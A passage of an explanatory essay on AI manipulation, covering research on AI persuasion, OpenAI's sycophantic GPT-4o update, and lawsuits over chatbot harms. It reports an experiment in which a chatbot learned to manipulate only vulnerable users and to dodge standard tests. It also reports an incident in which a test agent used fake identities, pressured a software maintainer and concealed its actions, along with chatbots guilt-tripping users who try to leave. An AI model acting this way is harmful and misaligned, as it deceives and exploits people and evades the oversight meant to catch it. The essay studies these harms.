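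The researchers first assumed that every user would reward bad advice. This was least plausible for therapy, so they split the patients into two groups. Some patients had notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement of harmful behaviour highly, unlike the rest, whose notes described them as independent. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2 per cent of the patients, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly.

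In one variation, the notes did not mention gullibility and the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, but the model still learned to indulge the patients who liked red.

### Why a small minority is enough

An invented example shows why such targeting pays. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20, or 2 per cent, are vulnerable. It can give each user an honest reply or an indulgent one. The other 980 users rate honest replies 8 and indulgent replies 3. The vulnerable users rate honest replies 4 and indulgent replies 9. The average ratings are then:

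- honest with everyone: (980 × 8 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 7.92
- indulgent with everyone: (980 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 1,000 = 3.12
- indulgent only with the vulnerable: (980 × 8 + 20 × 9) / 1,000 = 8.02

A model that can't tell its users apart gets the highest average rating by being honest. If it can tell them apart, it can raise that average from 7.92 to 8.02 by treating vulnerable users differently, which would look to the company like a small improvement to the product.

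A training method that learns from the best-rated conversations can magnify a gain as small as 0.1. If it uses the top sixteenth of 1,000 conversations, the model learns from about 62. The 20 indulged users give the highest ratings, so they could supply almost a third of those.

Recognition has to be accurate, however. Let *t* be the share of vulnerable users whom the model indulges and *f* the share of other users whom it indulges by mistake. Compared with honesty towards everyone, the average rating changes by

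0.02 × 5 × *t* − 0.98 × 5 × *f* = 0.1*t* − 4.9*f*.

Targeting raises the average rating only if *f* is less than *t*/49, so even a model that spots every vulnerable user must misjudge fewer than about 2 per cent of the others. When Williams and colleagues removed all differences from the users' opening messages and notes, the model had to guess from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of vulnerable users and 20 per cent of the rest. With the invented ratings, targeting at those rates would raise the average if half the users were vulnerable, but would lower it by almost a full point if only 2 per cent were.

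Companion chatbots often store information about their users, which makes it easier to target them individually. Paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answers.

### Attempts to prevent it, and the limits of the experiment

The problem was harder to fix than Williams and colleagues expected. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour fell only a little. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the assistant to stop lying about bookings and start steering customers away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

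Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the test scores did not differ from the original model's. The extra safety examples improved the therapy model's scores without making it much less harmful, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the problem was going away.

All the users were simulated, and a language model asked to play a gullible patient may reward flattery more consistently than any human would. The researchers concede that a booking tool that keeps failing is unrealistic, as is their assumption that harmful choices lead to good experiences and better ratings. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the 2 per cent result requires only that a small minority of real users give such ratings in some settings. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained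 on human feedback learned to mislead real people in lower-stakes tasks. Their own experiment shows that the four steps can happen, but not how often they happen in commercial products.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI supplied a real, though messier, example when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model sycophantic in ways the company had not intended. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in terms similar to the experiment's, as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge it.

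Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. ChatGPT's memory of the user also contributed in some cases.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a few expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, the results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI went with the users' view and released the update. By Sunday it could see that the model's behavior was a problem, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

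The company called the launch "the wrong call" and accepted that interpreting user feedback was its own responsibility. The users were the people at risk here, but the company admitted that the safety checks that could stop a launch mostly tested for harm by a malicious user, which is the danger in case B.

This account is limited because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, described its assessment of the cause as early, and had changed several things at once. Its shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on a forum popular with safety researchers, called that explanation "paper thin". It is also debatable whether flattery this obvious was manipulation, since people who noticed it could discount it, though a person in distress who took the praise as an honest opinion could not. Either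 way, the episode resembles the four steps closely enough to suggest that they can occur outside the laboratory.

### An agent puts pressure on a stranger

Events closely resembling Case C occurred in the summer of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

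In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after such a project, has to approve changes. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

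Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence with a hard task, but also accepts some blame for the conditions. It had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed.

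Anthropic responded to the incident by referring to "deliberately permissive conditions", while OpenAI promised to help strengthen the industry's testing practices (Gökmen, 2026, *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*). By the end of that month, Anthropic had promised in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to publish an in-depth analysis of this incident and earlier ones.

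Later experiments help to separate the effect of the conditions from that of the model. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Since all four started from the same point under similar conditions, something about Mythos 5 must have made a large difference. The replays don't show how often any of the models would reach that point. They also don't show that the other models are free of such problems, and in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in models from several companies when they recreated the test.

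XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement might not last outside a test.

Anthropic describes a case outside formal testing in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. By the earlier definitions, this was closer to coercion than to manipulation because the pressure on him was public. Outsiders can't easily know what instructions an agent's owner has given it, whereas AISI could check the transcripts of its own runs.

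### Can a model intend to manipulate?

The word "manipulator" suggests someone who intends to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues use a thin notion of intent that requires only evidence of planning. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* defends the same notion for legal use and adds that a system can have intent in this sense without reasoning as a human does.

Carroll and colleagues discuss several ways to define intent precisely. By one definition, which Ashton based on criminal law, a system intends a result if four conditions hold: it could have acted otherwise, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The office agent in case C could have waited for the manager. It can observe whether she approves the payment, and approval advances its task. Foresight is the difficult condition to check, because a language model's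 predictions are hard to read from its internal workings.

Another approach, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, avoids some of that difficulty by changing the situation and observing how the agent responds. Suppose testers make the manager ignore clients but always listen to auditors. If the agent then stops inventing clients and starts inventing auditors, its behaviour depends on what would influence her. If it goes on inventing clients, it may only be repeating a pattern from its training data.

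A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of its intent, because it may not reflect how the model really reaches an answer. Williams and colleagues read the therapy chatbot's reasoning and found that it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the patient. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but for this reason draw no firm conclusion about intent. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in Mythos 5. It often wrote, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of failure, whatever the model has written about being in a simulation.

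For preventing harm, the pattern of behaviour matters more than whether a model "really" intended it, but the vocabulary still affects how people think about blame. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is candid, but it describes the model as one would describe an employee with a bad character, and many people in the ethics community would prefer the company to describe it as a defective product.

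### Does blaming the model excuse its maker?

The ethics objection is that such language "misattributes agency", in the words of the DAIR statement. Saying that the chatbot in case A manipulated the girl can make the company seem like a bystander, or even a fellow victim. Talk of deceptive machines also works as advertising, because it makes them sound more capable than they are. So Gebru, Bender and their co-authors would rather name the people who chose the training data, the reward and the release date.

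The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to every description of a model as a cause. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems act unpredictably. OpenAI accepted responsibility for GPT-4o's flattery in a blog post and did not blame the model. That is easy to do in a blog post, though, and the company might have chosen other words if a court had been about to award damages.

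Safety researchers reply that people can know who is to blame and still not know how to prevent the behaviour. A regulator might fine the company in case A and order it to stop its chatbot from exploiting guilt, and the company might then filter the worst conversations out of its training data. If the result were like the booking experiment, the chatbot would drop the obvious appeals and find a subtler way to keep the girl talking. The company would have obeyed in good faith and still have a manipulative product. Discussing its own incident, AISI (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that researchers must also understand why models go beyond their limits, because people increasingly give them long tasks without supervision.

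An ethics advocate can answer that if a company can't make a safe companion chatbot, it doesn't have to sell one. This is the strongest part of the ethics position, and technical research doesn't refute it. But the argument doesn't cover an agent that causes trouble before anyone sells it, as happened at AISI.

The two positions are compatible if we treat cause and responsibility as separate questions. If a car's brakes fail because of a flaw in the metal, the manufacturer is still responsible. For AI systems, the comparison holds best when the company controlled the training, could foresee the problem and had an alternative. OpenAI meets all three conditions in the GPT-4o case, since it chose the reward, knew about the risk and could have delayed the release. The company in case A probably meets them too, and it can be responsible without having intended any manipulation. Carroll and colleagues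 cite the philosopher Baron's argument that a human manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company that rewards long conversations without asking why people stay comes close to that description.

Responsibility is harder to assign when control is divided. In the AISI incident, Anthropic had trained the model, while AISI had opened the internet connection and switched off the filters. Each could blame the other, and the replays suggest that each would be partly right. In case C, the employer and the developer could have the same dispute.

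A careful company might run every standard test and still release a model without foreseeing that it will mistreat 2 per cent of its users. It would be odd to call the company reckless, but one could still make it pay on the ground that it earned the profits and the users could not protect themselves. Putting the duty on the developer also makes practical sense. Williams and colleagues found that outside tests are likely to miss targeted behaviour, because the cues that trigger it come from the training conversations, which only the developer has.

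That brings the two communities closer than their vocabulary suggests. *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* quotes the DAIR statement's demand that companies document and disclose their training data, which its signatories wanted for accountability. A safety researcher looking for a hidden pattern of manipulation would want the same records and the users' ratings.

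## How strongly does AI influence people in experiments?

Williams and colleagues taught a chatbot to exploit vulnerable users, but the users were simulated. Real people may be harder to influence, and anyone campaigning against AI manipulation needs to know how much harder. Close to 100,000 people have taken part in recent experiments on AI influence. Most of these experiments measure persuasion broadly, including honest argument. A few test whether manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, make any difference.

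### Changing political opinions in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. The researchers had told each model to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

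The effect was 9.4 points on a scale of agreement in the average condition, and almost 12 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved from 40 to 50, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved.

GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and the gain for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift in their views.

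Much of a model's persuasiveness came from its post-training, the further training it receives after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need access to a leading company's model.

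Prompting mattered too. The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. So for the political operator in case B, who tailors lies to each voter's fears, the tailoring may matter less than the number of claims his chatbot can make.

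The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be the least accurate. Overall, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent when it was given other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

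The evidence suggests that the falsehoods didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model may make false claims because it has to keep producing claims and runs short of true ones.

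This makes the results hard to classify. Giving people accurate facts they can weigh for themselves is rational persuasion, even if a machine does it, but a stream of claims they have no time to check is closer to manipulation, especially if nearly a third are wrong. Agreement ratings can't show which happened to a particular participant.

### Elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion about candidates, which many people feel more strongly about than the policies discussed in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. Voters moved towards the candidate they liked less, and the abstract describes the effects as larger than those usually observed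 for video advertisements. According to a summary of the experiments, the conversations lasted three to five rounds and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) warns that the effects might not appear in real political settings. The models changed people's minds openly, so the experiment is good evidence of persuasion but weak evidence of manipulation, at least if manipulation has to be covert.

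### Competing with debaters and canvassers

People have always tried to change each other's minds, so AI persuasion matters more if it works better than persuasion by skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a human or to one of six advanced models. In the first three experiments they discussed British policies, except for the control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

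The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well, and the best of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers had held a median of around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
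|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coaching let the debaters study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They learned to make more claims in a conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no human persuader who was reliably better than the AI.

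AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to replies of human length at human speed. Normally it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across humans and machines, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

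In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These advantages mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments about the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not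 preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones.

### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied manipulation specifically, which the experiments above did not. They first distinguished propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. People often conflate the two. A salesman who tries to frighten every customer has a high propensity to manipulate, but his efficacy is zero if none of them changes their beliefs or behaviour.

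*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, some divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, and some chose between two invented health supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the risky fund. In one condition, the researchers gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In another, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. A comparison group read cards with equally one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

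The researchers measured propensity as the share of replies containing at least one of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. In the policy conversations, the share was 30.3 per cent when the model had instructions to manipulate and 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal. The second figure matters to safety researchers because nobody had asked for those tactics. Both rates are approximate because another language model did the counting, and it was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set of difficult ones.

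The researchers measured efficacy by comparing the odds of an outcome after talking with the model and after reading the cards. In the investment task, among people who already leaned towards the favoured fund or had no preference, 316 of 644 (49%) moved strongly towards it after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 99 of 588 (17%) after reading the cards. The odds ratio is (316/328) ÷ (99/489) = 4.76, but people were only about 2.9 times as likely to move. The percentages below for all three subjects come from the published counts and odds ratios.

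| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened existing view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: strengthened existing view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened existing view | 58% | 50% | 59% |

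On policy questions, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often but was not significantly more successful. The tactics may have added little to the effect of a one-sided conversation. A smaller trial suggests the same. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts. In the financial decisions, 62 per cent of those with a covertly manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36 per cent of the comparison group. For emotional decisions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. An agent also equipped with established psychological strategies was no more effective than one given only a manipulative objective.

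Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, but this does not mean that the tactics never work. In the health task, the model told to manipulate changed significantly more minds and strengthened more existing preferences than the model given only a goal. It also strengthened more existing preferences in the investment task. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say which tactics, if any, made the difference in the health and investment tasks. The model given only a goal was also told not to deceive, so deception by the other model may explain part of the gap.

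Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while those in which it maligned a group of people were more likely to change beliefs. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

Changes in behaviour were smaller than changes in belief. About 40 per cent of people signed a policy petition after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 34 per cent after reading the cards, but donations did not differ significantly. In the investment task, 62 per cent staked part of a real bonus, compared with 52 per cent. The model had no significant effect on behaviour in the health task. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, which is a reason for caution about basing global rules on British and American data.

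Efficacy in these studies counts everyone who changed their mind after the conversation, whether a manipulative line or a good argument moved them, so it doesn't measure successful manipulation alone. The researchers acknowledge this by calling it "persuasive efficacy". But they also argue that trying to get around someone's judgement wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. By that standard, the 8.8 per cent matters whatever the participants went on to do.

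### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to end a conversation with a companion chatbot. In real conversations with three chatbots, between 11 and 23 per cent of users said goodbye instead of just closing the app. Users who had talked for longer were more likely to say goodbye.

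The researchers then tested six companion apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of the conversation. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and they classified the app's reply. In the five entertainment and companionship apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret, and some described grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 conversations, so a companion chatbot can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

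To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. One group received a friendly goodbye in return, and on average they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. Every manipulative reply kept people longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average.

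The paper's summary describes the increase in engagement as "up to 14×", but the baseline was very small. The best tactic kept people chatting for only another minute and a half, and the participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye because the researchers had asked them to. They also don't seem to have enjoyed the extra time. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite.

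The results are mixed for the girl in case A. A reply much like her chatbot's, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people in the conversation for 42 seconds, and feelings of guilt did not explain why. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to be weak in a single conversation with a stranger. They also found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier conversation, but they tested only the "one more thing" reply, which depends on curiosity. Neither result is strong evidence about guilt after months of nightly conversations.

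A company looking at these figures would have little reason to give up the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply. In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving the replies. Clinging or coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. The "one more thing" reply did neither, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

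### Flattery and quarrels

Another way to keep users is to tell them they are right. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* described how user ratings probably contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o, and experiments help explain why people rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked with the sycophantic model were less willing to try to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again.

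One possible cause is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view.

The evidence doesn't fully support the word "dependence" in the title. Users said they would use the model again, but people can intend to return to anything useful. The combination of results is still troubling, because users preferred the model that gave them worse advice about other people. Their ratings and complaints would not alert the company to the problem.

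### From percentage points to people

The size of a shift in an experiment is not a forecast of how many people a real campaign would persuade. In the DeepMind policy task, the model given only a goal changed the minds of about 14 more people in every 100 than the cards did. If a campaign used a chatbot on a million people who oppose a policy, and the same difference held for all of them, it would change about 140,000 more minds than the cards would.

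But most people will never talk with the chatbot, many who start will soon stop, and some who change their minds will change them back. Let *N* be the number of opponents, *e* the share who encounter the chatbot, *a* the share of those who pay attention for a full conversation, *d* the extra share who change sides, and *r* the share of the effect that remains later. The number of people still affected is

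*N* × *e* × *a* × *d* × *r*.

Suppose that 5 per cent encounter the chatbot and a fifth of them have a full conversation. These two figures are invented, but the other two come from experiments. The extra share who change sides is 0.14, and the share of AI's effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after five to ten months is also 0.14.

- After exposure: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 people
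- After attention: 50,000 × 0.2 = 10,000 people
- Changed sides: 10,000 × 0.14 = 1,400 people
- Still changed months later: 1,400 × 0.14 = 196 people

So 140,000 becomes about 200. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that switches from one side to the other fade at the same rate as shifts in average opinion. If the vote takes place the day after the conversations, the effect has no time to fade and the figure is 1,400, enough to decide a close local election. If the persuasion comes from an assistant that half the population already uses, the figure is 14,000. Repeated conversations might renew the effect or might bore people, but nobody has tested which.

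### What sceptics can still say

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears about generative AI and elections went beyond the evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly sceptical about election deepfakes. These doubts rest on several claims, and the experiments support some more than others.

The claim that political opinions hardly ever change now looks too strong, and Rand told Scientific American that the 2025 results are evidence against it. AI is now more persuasive than people in text conversations between strangers, though it was reasonable to doubt this a few years ago, when a review of earlier systems found no difference on average. The effects are also hard to dismiss as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because a small part of the shift remained months later.

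In the largest experiments, giving AI personal data about people barely made it more persuasive. So far, this supports the sceptics who doubted the common fear that AI would sway voters by tailoring its arguments to each person's psychology.

Their best argument is about how many people AI reaches, and persuasion researchers largely accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would hold long, demanding political discussions with an AI unless they were paid. The 2026 paper adds that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a widely seen advertisement can have more influence than a more persuasive chatbot that few people use. The gap in reach may be narrowing, however. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every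 week, sometimes about politics.

The experiments provide very little evidence against scepticism about deepfakes, so an advocate who cites them in that debate is citing the wrong evidence. The studies show that a 14-minute conversation can change someone's opinion, whereas a deepfake is usually a picture, video or recording that many people see once and that doesn't respond to them.

The argument about exposure also doesn't help much with companion chatbots, because people already use them, pay attention to them, and may come back every night. It remains uncertain how much harm another minute and a half of use does, and whether that harm accumulates.

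### Evidence that both communities could accept

A shared campaign needs findings that neither side will later reject. The persuasion results are good candidates because the samples are large, the researchers preregistered the main experiments, and the central finding has held up across several countries and models. The ethics community may reasonably hesitate because Google DeepMind tested its own model and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the comparison with human experts. But Akbulut and colleagues have published their protocols and much of their material, so critics who distrust Google DeepMind can repeat the studies.

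Evidence about covert manipulation is thinner, partly because researchers may not cause serious harm to volunteers. They use invented supplements, imaginary investments and bonuses of a pound or a few dollars. They can hide a model's goal for half an hour, but they have to reveal it afterwards. Neither community has the experiment it most wants. The ethics community worries about people like the girl in case A, but the studies by Hackenburg et al. and De Freitas et al. recruited only adults, and the DeepMind studies did not cover companionship or romance. The safety community worries about people like the manager in case C, but none of these experiments tested whether an AI agent could talk its supervisor into approving something she should have refused.

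The largest gap in the evidence is on long relationships. A typical conversation in these studies lasted around a quarter of an hour, while people can talk with a companion chatbot for months. No ethics board would let researchers assign a lonely teenager to a manipulative chatbot for a year, but companies already have records of how their users behave over such periods. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 20,810 conversations from a year of Flourish's records to learn how people say goodbye. Similar access to records from apps that try to stop users leaving could show what happens to the users who stay.

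## What harm does manipulation do, and to whom?

Keeping someone in a conversation for another minute and a half is a measurable effect, but it isn't obviously a harm. Nor is a ten-point shift in a political opinion, if the new opinion is better founded than the old one. Anyone who calls an influence harmful has to say what it damages, and writers on AI manipulation have at least four answers:

1. It wrongs a person by interfering with their autonomy, even if nothing bad follows.
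2. It injures a person's health, finances or relationships.
3. It damages shared knowledge and democratic choice.
4. It weakens human control over AI systems.

The ethics community writes mostly about loss of autonomy, injury and damage to democracy. Both communities worry about damage to shared knowledge, but the safety community considers loss of control over AI the most important harm. A single case of manipulation can cause several of these harms, but showing each one requires different evidence.

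### A wrong without an injury

People are entitled to make their own decisions, and a manipulator takes over part of someone else's decision. Susser and colleagues, the Council of Europe's ministers, and Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind all accept some version of this argument.

On this view, the wrong is in how the influence works, so the outcome neither proves nor disproves it. The useful evidence is what the company trained the system to achieve, what the person knew, and whether they would have objected if they had known more. In case A, a researcher could tell the girl that the company rewarded the system for long conversations in training, and ask whether she still regards staying as her own choice. Her answer alone would be weak evidence, because people defend decisions they have already made, but similar answers from hundreds of users would be hard to dismiss.

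Legislators rarely consider a wrong of this kind enough to justify a ban. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Courts and the public recognise injuries more readily. The best-known alleged injury from a chatbot is the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian high school student. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which makes a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

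The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts" (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to OpenAI, the chatbot told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and he told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company also attributed any harm to his misuse of the product.

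Both accounts are claims by parties to a lawsuit. They conflict less than they appear to, because a chatbot could recommend help a hundred times and still validate a boy's worst thoughts in between. It is difficult to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

The case has moved slowly. In early 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) includes Raine among them. By 1 December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service,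 the stricter rules of product liability would not apply.

Lawyers disagree about how that argument will end. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a law journal's site, points out that courts have usually treated software as a service. But National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the court in a similar case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, treated a chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features.

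Even if the Raines win, that might not establish that ChatGPT manipulated their son, because none of their three claims requires proof of manipulation. A company can be negligent without exploiting anyone's judgement. Some later plaintiffs do allege manipulation. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works alleged that months of "psychological manipulation" by ChatGPT had led to psychosis.

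A civil court decides what probably happened to one person. To find out how often chatbots contribute to such injuries, researchers would need to compare similar users over time. Companies already compare versions of their products on randomly chosen users, so a company could remove a suspect feature for half of them and record whether that half sleeps better, sees friends more often or has fewer crises than the other half.

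### Harm to people the manipulator never contacted

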